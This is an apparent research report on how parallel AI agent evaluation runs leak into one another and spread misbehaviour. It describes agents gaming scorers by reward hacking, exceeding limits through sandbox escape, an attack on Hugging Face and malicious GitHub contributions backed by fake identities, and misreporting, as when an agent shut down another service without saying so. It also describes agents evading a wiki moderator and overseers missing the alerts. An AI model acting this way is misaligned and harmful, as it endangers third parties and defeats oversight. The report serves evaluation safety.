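| Handover to a longer run, July 9 | No | Only for the questions and answers |
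| Attack on Hugging Face, July 10–13 | The first steps, probably | For its speed and division of labour |
| Break-in at OpenAI, July 19 | Not by the route the agents took | No, the material was days old |

This sorting is a judgement based on records, because neither OpenAI nor METR reran the evaluation with isolated agents or a different schedule. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, so METR could not compare them with agents that never found it. METR also could not query the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. For now, outsiders therefore cannot use this model to run the four-group comparison described earlier.

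METR's investigation had other limits. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the accounts of training in May and the break-in on July 19 rest on OpenAI's investigation. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, to analyse them. Those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. The broad sequence of events is more reliable than the detailed claims about motives, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own technical records of the break-in.

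Even with these gaps, the record is detailed enough to compare two changes that OpenAI might have made. If it had kept the shared server but run the agents one at a time, the outage would probably not have happened, and agents could not have coordinated live. But notes, credentials and stolen keys would still have built up on the server for each new agent to find. It would also have been impractical, since 20,000 runs in sequence take more than two years even at an hour each. If OpenAI had instead kept the runs parallel and given each one its own package server, erased at the end, an agent would have found no notes or keys from other agents there, and no traffic revealing that others were running. This would have removed much more of the danger than running the agents one at a time, and taken far less time. It would not have kept every agent inside, because a private server with internet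 access and the same security holes still offers a single agent a way out. Once outside, agents could also have met on public websites, and METR found that some of them did exchange files that way.

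## Whether separate runs are really separate

Two runs are isolated when nothing that happens in one can change the starting conditions, behaviour or result of the other. Casheekar and Tangirala call this cross-unit separation. Isolated runs can still fail for the same reason, and runs in separate sandboxes are not necessarily isolated.

Some interference can happen only while runs overlap, such as one agent answering another's question or using up memory that another needs. An evaluator can prevent this by starting each run after the last one ends. That alone cannot prevent carryover, where one run leaves something behind for another, because carryover does not require overlap.

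### Paths between sandboxes

The most direct evidence about ordinary evaluation software comes from the audit by Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The audit covers 14 set-ups for agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or call business software. For most of them, the researchers read the source code and documentation to see what the runs would share. They also ran five tests.

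The researchers tested mini-SWE-agent without an AI model. They created a marker in one container, checked that a second container could not read it, and then passed it across using only the kind of commands an agent would have. This worked because the software did not give each run its own network, so both containers joined the same default network. The transfer failed when the researchers switched off networking in the receiving container, but that container could still run commands locally.

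Other set-ups drew the boundary in different places:

| Set-up | What runs share | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (coding) | The default container network | Markers crossed |
| Harbor (various tasks) | No network, since each project has its own | The attempt to read across failed |
| Inspect's generated templates | No network inside the sandbox | Confirmed from the source code |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | The websites and login accounts | A possible channel, which the researchers did not test |
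| SWE-bench Pro (coding), scoring stage | A workspace for each task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| τ-bench (customer service), retail tasks | Nothing, since each trial loads fresh data | Two copies stayed independent |

In WebArena, each agent can have its own browser, but the browsers all connect to the same websites and databases. The scheduling software reduces interference between simultaneous runs by holding back tasks that depend on one another, but a run can still find something that an earlier one saved on a site. In SWE-bench Pro, runs that are separate while the agents work could still interfere with one another when the scorer tests the agents' code.

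An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a benchmark's name whether its runs are isolated. Wu and colleagues found public launch instructions that run well-known benchmarks on several cloud services, each with its own isolation boundaries. Their audit showed that a path between containers existed, but an agent might never have found it, because they told the receiving container where to find the sender. OpenAI's agents did find such a path when they used the package server to exchange messages.

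### Why a reset can fail

Cleaning up between runs can fail when a change made by the earlier run takes effect late. In the delayed-write experiment described earlier, the second run of each pair began by resetting the shared value to the correct one. This erased the first run's change if it had taken effect immediately. But a change delayed by as little as 25 milliseconds arrived after the reset and overwrote the correct value.

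A longer gap between runs would have prevented this problem, because the late change would have arrived before the second run reset the value. But a longer gap would not help with leftovers that the reset does not cover, such as a password on a server or an account on an outside website.

The delay also made the first run's score wrong. All 200 changes eventually succeeded, but a scorer that checked as soon as the agent stopped recorded only 50 successes. Waiting for the change to finish corrected the score but left the altered value in place for the next run, so an evaluator has to fix the two problems separately.

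Casheekar and Tangirala then checked what ten public evaluation protocols disclose, including those of SWE-bench and the cyber benchmark Cybench. All ten described how they reset or deliberately kept data, eight of them fully. Only three gave full evidence for counting their runs separately. Six did not explain what happens to operations still under way when the agent stops. These counts do not show how many benchmarks have contaminated results, because they picked the ten to cover a range of designs, a single reviewer did the coding, and the evaluators may have safeguards they did not disclose.

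Some evaluators openly state that their runs may not have been fully separate. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested agents on 60 bioinformatics problems. Each run began with an empty working folder and a new agent process, but Kassis notes that the cloud container might have hosted an earlier run. This tells readers that other traces of the earlier run could have remained on the machine.

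### Meeting places on the internet

An evaluator can rebuild an internal server but not the public internet. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, to compare an existing range with a new one. It ran the agents in virtual machines to separate them from its other systems, and none tried to break out. But AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and some used it to reach GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and review one another's changes.

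The most serious activity came from a Mythos 5 agent that apparently mistook a public software project for part of its task. It tried to get malicious code accepted into the project and invented identities to pressure the maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent used a second account to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report.

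One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there, and other agents found and used them. AISI describes this as collaboration between agents being tested at the same time, but also says that "subsequent agents" used the material. Some of this may therefore have been contact between overlapping runs, and some may have been later runs using what earlier ones had left. The accounts and files would have been just as available if AISI had run the agents one at a time.

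Carryover may also have occurred between different models. According to Noqta (2026), a secondary account of the incident, the only GPT-5.6 Sol run on AISI's list used an access credential that another agent had left exposed. AISI's own summary does not attribute that run to carryover, so this detail should be treated with caution.

A much larger case involved DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit and few people still used. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it as a message board. They first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). In June they began addressing one another, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen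 names. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The number of names only roughly indicates the number of agents, since an agent could use several names or share one.

Much of this carryover looks deliberate. Willison infers from the messages that the agents had a time limit, which gave them a reason to leave material for one another. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach them last. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst of edits on July 1 and 2. If OpenAI had staggered its runs over those weeks, the agents could still have read the pages.

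Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognised what was happening at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd uncovered it in late August while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. They belong to a group of independent researchers that Fortune (2026) calls the Nightingale collective. According to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board but disputed the word "hacking". Ars Technica describes the setting as probably an internal test of hacking ability, so the episode may have involved evaluation, training or both.

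It is still unclear how thousands of runs came to use the same obscure website. Wu and colleagues list several possibilities: an unnoticed internal channel, something in the tasks that pointed to the site, independent discovery, or information already on the web. If the tasks led agents to the wiki, closing every path between their sandboxes would not have kept them apart. Blocking agents from writing to outside websites would have worked in any of these cases.

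### Traces left by reading

Even an agent that only searches the web can leave traces that later agents find. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes how some commercial websites turn each search into a permanent public page, with the search terms in its address. When an agent tested a guess by searching such a site, later agents could find that guess in the page's address. One agent worked out that "multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle".

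These pages did not contain answers, but an agent could still learn from them which guesses others had tried, and suspect that it was taking a test. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* compares them to the scent trails that ants use to coordinate without meeting. It suggests that agents might one day use web traces to settle on a common meeting place. The agent in Anthropic's example did much less than this, only recognising that other agents had left the traces.

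Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores because some agents had found leaked benchmark material, not because of the search traces. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73% for a single agent and from 86.81% to 86.57% for a team of agents. For the team, an improved check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic reran them with the leaks blocked, and the team still answered 8 correctly. The leaks therefore changed each score by only about a quarter of a percentage point. These corrections do not measure the effect of the search traces on scores, which could be even smaller.

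A published record of a whole run is more useful to a later agent than a list of guesses. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on training and testing agents that do long web searches, describes a model that found another agent's record of working on the same question, including the answer and how that agent reached it. In a second case, a model found the correct answer in a research paper, along with a description of how an earlier agent had reached it on its second attempt. Such records can come from another organisation's evaluation, so evaluators cannot remove them by changing their own schedules. Running the whole benchmark at once helps slightly, because search engines have less time to index what the first runs leave behind.

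### Competition for the same machines

Runs can also interfere with each other without exchanging any information. If too many share a machine, each gets less processing power, and an agent that would otherwise have succeeded may run out of time and be scored as a failure. Engineers call this variation infrastructure noise.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands, changed its limits for this reason in version 4.0. Its developers ran each task with far more time, processing power and memory than it needed, then chose lower limits that did not affect the scores, a method taken from Anthropic's work on infrastructure noise. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but part of the improvement may come from the developers repairing some tasks and removing others. The new limits only help if each run receives the resources it is allotted,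 and a limit that works on a lightly loaded machine may be too low when that machine hosts 128 sandboxes.

Failures at the model provider can produce an even larger false effect. Kassis compared a one-line instruction with long, profession-specific ones on a set of science questions. On the first attempt, agents with the short instruction answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, against 71.6% with the long ones. But many of the short requests had failed at the provider. After retries, the figures were 71.4% and 72.2%, so almost all of the original gap of nearly 18 points came from the failed requests. Kassis attributes the failures to the length or format of the requests, so this is not a measurement of overload.

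Spreading runs out reduces the risk of overloading the service, but it also gives the provider more time to change the model between runs. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on testing agents that probe computer security, warns that a provider may update a model or redirect its name to a different version, and that the evaluator can't control this. It recommends running comparisons in parallel or within the shortest possible period. Two agents tested together may both score lower than they would on an idle service, but the difference between their scores is more likely to come from the agents themselves.

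An agent can also take resources from another program on purpose. In *CLASHBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built 268 cases in which a program was already using something the agent's task needed, such as memory, a network port or a meeting room. They confirmed that the task worked when the resource was free, failed while the program held it, and worked again once the program released it. The agent had enough access to stop the program but no permission to do so. The proper response was to look for another way to do the task and, if there was none, to report the conflict and let the user decide.

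Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and left the existing program broken in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, or about one in seven of all runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. In one run, GPT-5.5 needed a graphics processor for a training job, found another service using it, shut that service down, and reported only that training was under way. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing tasks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

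The 44.5% figure is not an estimate of how often agents sabotage other evaluation runs, because the programs they disrupted were not evaluation runs and every case was designed to contain a conflict. Containers normally prevent this kind of interference by hiding their programs from agents in other containers. The result matters more when runs share a graphics processor, a database or an account without such a barrier. Staggering those runs would help, because an agent cannot shut down a run that has already finished. In a parallel evaluation, a run that another agent disrupted might look like a failure by its own agent.

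### When parallel and sequential results agree

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), a security benchmark for coding agents, provides the best published evidence that parallel runs can stay separate. To save time, its software builds each test application once and reuses it. Locks prevent two runs from using the same copy at once, and each parallel worker claims its own container. Steinberg and Gal ran a set of tasks both with eight workers in parallel and with one worker in sequence. All 156 pairs of results matched.

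If the pairs are independent, zero disagreements out of 156 means the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1.9%, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence against frequent accidental interference in that set-up. An evaluator who found 20 mismatches would know to investigate, and the check requires little more than running part of the evaluation twice.

The perfect match is slightly surprising, though, because a coding agent's results normally vary between runs. If randomness changed just 5% of the verdicts, the chance that all 156 would match is about 1 in 3,000. Either the agents were unusually consistent on these tasks, or the two conditions tested some of the same finished code. In the second case, the check would have tested the containers and the scorer, and would show little about how agents behave when they run together. It is unclear from Steinberg and Gal's description which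 explanation is correct.

The comparison could also miss some interference. Each result was either vulnerable or secure, so two runs could affect each other's work without changing either verdict. If the single worker also reused a container, leftovers from earlier runs could have influenced both conditions in the same way. The test covered one of the benchmark's ten applications, and eight workers form only 28 possible pairs, compared with 44,850 for 300 simultaneous runs.

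A more basic limit is that the agents had ordinary programming tasks and no apparent reason to look for one another. The locks stopped them from colliding by accident. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and days to spend on them, and they searched for anything that might help. An evaluator who wants to rely on isolation against such agents would first need to try to defeat it, as Wu and colleagues did with their markers. This can reveal paths that a determined agent could use, so it complements a check for accidental interference.

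### How false independence distorts safety results

When runs affect one another, an evaluation provides less information than the same number of independent runs would. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each connected group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

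Suppose 1,000 runs use 50 servers, with 20 runs on each, and the correlation between results on the same server is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the evaluation is only as precise as 345 independent runs. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. An evaluator who ignores the correlation will be too confident about small differences between models.

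Measures of repeated success can be off by much more. τ-bench uses a score called pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that an evaluator can still calculate pass^*k* when runs are connected, but that it no longer measures that probability. Suppose agents attempt a dangerous task in groups of three, and half the groups find a useful hint on a shared server. Each agent succeeds 90% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, so the average success rate is 50%. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance that all three agents succeed. The real chance is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%. For three isolated agents that never see the hint, it is 0.1%.

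Overload or a disrupted run can hide a dangerous ability, while a shared answer makes a model look more capable than it is and might lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. More runs under the same conditions will not correct either error and will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

AISI's incident shows how this affects estimates of misbehaviour. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs were independent, the nine with incidents give a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. But AISI says the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours. In the extreme case, where one agent started the trouble and the other eight followed what it had left behind, the rate at which an agent goes wrong by itself would be 1 in 43, or about 2%. The 21% would still describe what happened on an open internet where agents could find what another had left, but it would be a poor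 prediction for isolated runs. The comparison between models is also uncertain. If Noqta's account is right, the one GPT-5.6 Sol run might have stayed within its limits if no other agent had left a credential exposed.

Casheekar and Tangirala recommend that evaluators model the connection between runs that have been in contact, or count each connected group as one result. This keeps evaluators from overstating the precision of their results, but it does not undo the contact.

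Grouping also depends on knowing which runs were connected, which an ordinary transcript may not show. A transcript can record that an agent requested a change but not whether the change later took effect. Casheekar and Tangirala propose keeping a separate list of everything that might outlast a run, such as unfinished operations, new accounts and stored files. For each item, the evaluator notes its last known state, which other runs it could reach, and the evidence that someone has cancelled or removed it. The evaluator also needs to check the systems themselves, because an agent will not list a file it is hiding.

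## How misbehaviour spreads between runs

A path between two runs causes harm only if an agent acts on what it finds there. An agent can start a forbidden course of action itself or adopt one from another agent. Testing agents separately measures only how often they start one. If agents are much more likely to adopt a forbidden course of action than to start one, a model that looks safe in separate tests can still cause many incidents when its runs share a server.

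### Copying a teammate's cheat

The largest experiments on this question concern reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment before collecting the data.

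Each agent received a programming problem with several tests. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

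Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

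A cheat could spread because agents see a method that works, or because they take the "accepted" mark to mean that cheating is allowed. Vaid tested these explanations by changing only the mark. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Both the apparent permission and the method itself therefore contribute to the spread. Blocking one agent's forbidden action doesn't stop other agents from learning it if they can still read the attempt.

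Permission also affected how often agents started cheating. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A careless line in the instructions can make many runs misbehave independently, which an observer may mistake for spread.

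Vaid's largest experiment shows how hard it is to tell copied cheating from cheating with other causes. Each network had 256 positions, and each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no marks. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were honest. On the first problem, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But 11% is about 21 agents, and only six could have seen the planted cheat, so most of the early cheating was not copied from it. Discouragement may explain this early cheating, since in a separate test 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none that saw an empty record. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

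The habit of cheating also carried over poorly to new agents. When agents solved two problems in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Separate runs are more like the second case. A copied cheat is therefore most dangerous when many runs attempt the same task, or when it works on every task, as the OpenAI agents' cheat was meant to.

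Models differ widely in how readily they copy cheating from other models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then gave their code to other models as examples. Given ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheating strategy in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. However, when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again with feedback, it cheated in about 25% of cases. A short test may therefore underestimate how often agents copy cheating during long runs on impossible tasks.

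### Continuing another agent's plan

Cheating on a programming test is fairly mild misbehaviour. Wu and colleagues tested more serious actions with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace scenarios covering matters such as refunds, software releases and medical privacy. In each scenario the agent had two tools for looking up information, a third that would cause harm, and a fourth that would resolve the problem safely.

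The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the tested model received a legitimate task. In the second, it received a direct request to take a harmful action. In the third, the researchers gave the same harmful request to a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals. The Qwen model looked up the facts and chose the harmful action, but the researchers stopped it before the action took effect. They then presented this unfinished work to the tested model as its own history, with the instruction "Continue". They counted harm only if the tested model itself carried out the harmful action.

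| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inserted unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The models caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases with an unsafe history. Comparing the unsafe history with a direct request is more informative, because the history also contained a harmful request. Qwen's 95% mostly reflects its compliance with such requests. DeepSeek gives clearer evidence that the history itself had an effect, because in nine of the 20 scenarios it caused harm only after receiving the history, and in none did it cause harm only after the direct request.

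A ready-made action seems to spread misbehaviour more than a long explanation does. In a further test with shortened histories, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the history ended with a complete tool request, and in none of the 38 where it broke off during reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek caused no harm with any shortened history, but it never resolved the problem safely either, so this was inaction rather than resistance. If the same holds for shared servers, leftover commands and credentials that still work are more dangerous than leftover discussion.

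These percentages are imprecise because each model attempted each scenario only once per condition. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero harmful results in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The histories are also artificial. An agent has less reason to follow a stranger's note it finds on a server than to continue work that its own record shows is half finished.

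Vaid's results suggest that artificial material does not always exaggerate the effect. Agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared to come from a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared to come from their own earlier attempt. They also copied cheats written by agents more often than cheats written by the experimenters, in 48 cases compared with 11. These comparisons concern programming cheats, so they may not apply to refunds or medical records.

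### How many agents joined the attack

In the Hugging Face attack, agents responded to real messages from other agents. METR counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the OpenAI message board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then rose rapidly. As in Vaid's experiments, many more agents joined once a method had visibly worked.

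Most of these agents also had their own reason to join, which was to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 100 whose reasoning METR analysed, only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A few considered alerting a person, but none tried.

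Agents could also restrain each other through messages. One agent found a way to send email and asked on the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

The 90% figure covers agents that were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so it does not apply to runs in general. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. The research model behind most of the attack also tended to improvise ways to communicate, which OpenAI believes grew out of training with an official tool for working with other agents. In one training run that contributed to the model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. A new version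 of a model may therefore be more likely than the last to join in misbehaviour, even if the evaluator keeps the same schedule.

### When one case becomes many

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R0, the average number of people that one case infects when everyone else is still susceptible. For agents,

R0 = contacts per misbehaving run × chance of adoption.

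A contact is another run that reads the misbehaving run's material before someone stops that run or removes what it left behind.

Suppose each misbehaving run has four contacts, and each contact has a 40% chance of adopting the behaviour. The average number of new cases per case, R0, is then 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The behaviour can keep growing, with one case leading on average to 1.6 new cases in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 4.1 in the third. If the contacts act independently, there is still about a 23% chance that the behaviour dies out because too few of the early contacts adopt it. If it does take off in a large group where contacts are random, the standard epidemic model predicts that it will eventually reach about 64% of runs.

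Halving the contacts to two brings R0 down to 0.8, so each generation is smaller than the last. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 affected runs per starting case, including the starting case itself. Ten independent starting cases would therefore still lead to about 50 affected runs in all. Halving the contacts again, to one, would reduce that to about 17.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same threshold in terms of contacts. An idea tends to spread when each agent that has adopted it meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of adoption, so an idea with a 10% chance needs more than ten contacts. The researchers designed messages to make agents adopt a new belief and pass it on. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5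 all resisted a message that called for AI to dominate humans. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

One likely reason that 90% of agents still joined an attack is that persuading an agent to take up a new goal is harder than offering it a new way to reach a goal it already has. The agents on OpenAI's board were already trying to pass their tests, and the attack looked like a way to do it. A model that ignores propaganda might therefore still copy a useful cheat.

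Difficult tasks make this kind of spread more likely. Hu and colleagues derive a version of R0 for agents that learn from code that has passed a leaky test:

R = *k*θ/*u*,

where *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts a cheat when one of those examples contains it, and *u* is its success rate without cheating. Suppose *k* is 5 and θ is 10%. If agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.63 and cheats become rarer, because plenty of honest solutions dilute them. If agents solve only 30%, R is 1.67 and cheats become more common. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the researchers estimated an R above 1 when the shared code included comments justifying the cheat, and the cheating did grow from one agent to the next. An evaluation with many impossible tasks thus gives agents a reason to cheat and leaves few honest solutions to copy instead.

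### Whether contacts rise with concurrency

Runs in closed sandboxes have no contact with each other, so R0 is zero even with 10,000 simultaneous runs of a model that would copy every cheat it saw. If each run can reach a fixed number of others, as in Vaid's networks, adding runs means a chain of copying can grow larger, but R0 stays the same.

On a shared message board, a misbehaving run may reach more runs as concurrency rises, because every active agent can read every post. Suppose it reaches 0.4% of the runs active at the same time, and each run it reaches has a 40% chance of adopting the misbehaviour. With 1,000 active runs, it reaches four, and R0, the average number that adopt the misbehaviour from it, is 1.6. With 500, it reaches two, and R0 is 0.8. R0 crosses 1 at 625 active runs, so in such an evaluation a change in concurrency alone could determine whether misbehaviour keeps spreading.

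But this assumes that posts disappear when the runs end. Suppose the evaluator starts 500 runs, waits for them to finish and then starts another 500 on the same board. A post from the first group reaches two runs in that group and two more in the second, so it has four contacts again, and lower concurrency has only slowed the spread. To keep R0 at 0.8, the evaluator has to clear the board between groups.

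The number of contacts is also limited, because an agent can read only so much. One agent on OpenAI's board found the main list so crowded that it created its own inbox. METR found that 53 agents posted in the first three hours, but only 23 more posted for the first time in the next three. Later growth came partly from new launches. We can't tell from these figures how much concurrency mattered, because the board was getting older and fuller as the number of agents changed.

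The experiments don't settle this either, because they all included contact by design and none varied concurrency alone. Vaid came closest by placing agents in teams of 7 or 256 with an empty record. None of the 155 agents in small teams cheated, and 2 of the 159 in large teams did, so team size made no clear difference when there was nothing to read.

Most of the contact in these experiments did not require runs to overlap. Vaid's agents read code from the previous round, the tested models in RogueHandoff-20 took over work that had already stopped, and Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain from one agent to the next. The same contact could occur in an evaluation that ran its agents one at a time, so although these results are strong evidence that sharing work is dangerous, they are weak evidence that running agents at the same time is.

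Vaid's network experiment could be adapted to test whether running agents at the same time increases cheating. An experimenter would run the same total number of agents either all at once or in small groups, with each agent reading six submissions in both cases. A second comparison would let agents read everything their group had posted. If cheating rose with group size only in the second comparison, concurrency would matter because it gives each agent more to read, and limiting what agents can read would work as well as running fewer at once.

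### Making agents less likely to join

An evaluator can also lower R0 by reducing the chance of adoption, however the runs are scheduled. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheat with no mark led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings work better before the record shows the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no mark, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

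Evaluators can act before an honest agent speaks up. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, made agents almost completely immune to the self-spreading messages used in the study.

The production instructions that cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in OpenAI's test may work in a similar way. They are the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI's research evaluations normally use shorter, generic instructions.

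The result is preliminary, and OpenAI writes only that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best case rather than the average. The prompt and the software changed together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. OpenAI also does not say whether the agents could read messages from other agents. If they could not, the test measured only how often agents start an attack, not how often they join one. A hundredfold drop in that rate would reduce ten expected incidents to 0.1 among isolated runs. But if agents still copied one another as readily and R0 stayed at 1.6, a single case could still spread.

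Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade cheating, and most agents still copied an accepted cheat, so production instructions may also fail when an agent sees another agent's attack plan. An evaluator could check this by running agents under those instructions with and without such a plan in view. The same test could show whether the instructions distort the measurement of cyber ability. If scores on solvable tasks stay the same while attacks on other systems fall, the evaluator can keep the instructions even when the test requires the cyber filters to be off.

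## What overseers saw and missed

Misbehaviour that spreads between runs continues until someone stops it, which usually takes six steps. The evaluation system has to record what the agent did, and a monitor or security tool has to flag it. Someone then has to read the flagged material, interpret it correctly and, if they can't order a shutdown themselves, escalate it to a person who can. Finally, someone has to stop the runs, including those nobody has flagged.

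If each of the six steps works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six work 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. Perfect flagging would raise this to only 59%. A late shutdown therefore doesn't prove that overseers had too many runs to watch. To blame concurrency, one would have to find the failed step and show that it would have gone better with fewer runs active.

### OpenAI's alerts from May to July

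OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before they connected their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI gives the following sequence:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
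| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigating the server outage found an administrator-level break-in | They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
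| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

The May sighting came about six weeks before the July attack. The team noticed both problems from a single agent's behaviour, so the number of runs did not hide them. It is unclear whether the team underestimated what it saw or told someone who did not act.

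The June 27 alert concerned a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. Agents had taken administrator control of the package server only the evening before. The responders identified the message board and saw that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought the port sweep was part of the test, since agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to behave like attackers.

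Two days later, agents began running their own code on the server. Nobody recognised the administrator-level break-in until July 5, nine days after it began and about eight days after the first alert. A faster monitor could have helped staff find it at most about a day sooner. They could have found it a week sooner if they had made a different decision on June 27 and then investigated the server instead of just restarting the evaluation.

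By July 5, a team had seen the message board and responders had named it in their findings. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or its significance. This looks like an escalation failure. It also affected the repair, which left thousands of runs sharing a server. The first of the new runs that METR examined started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents had internet access again about three hours later.

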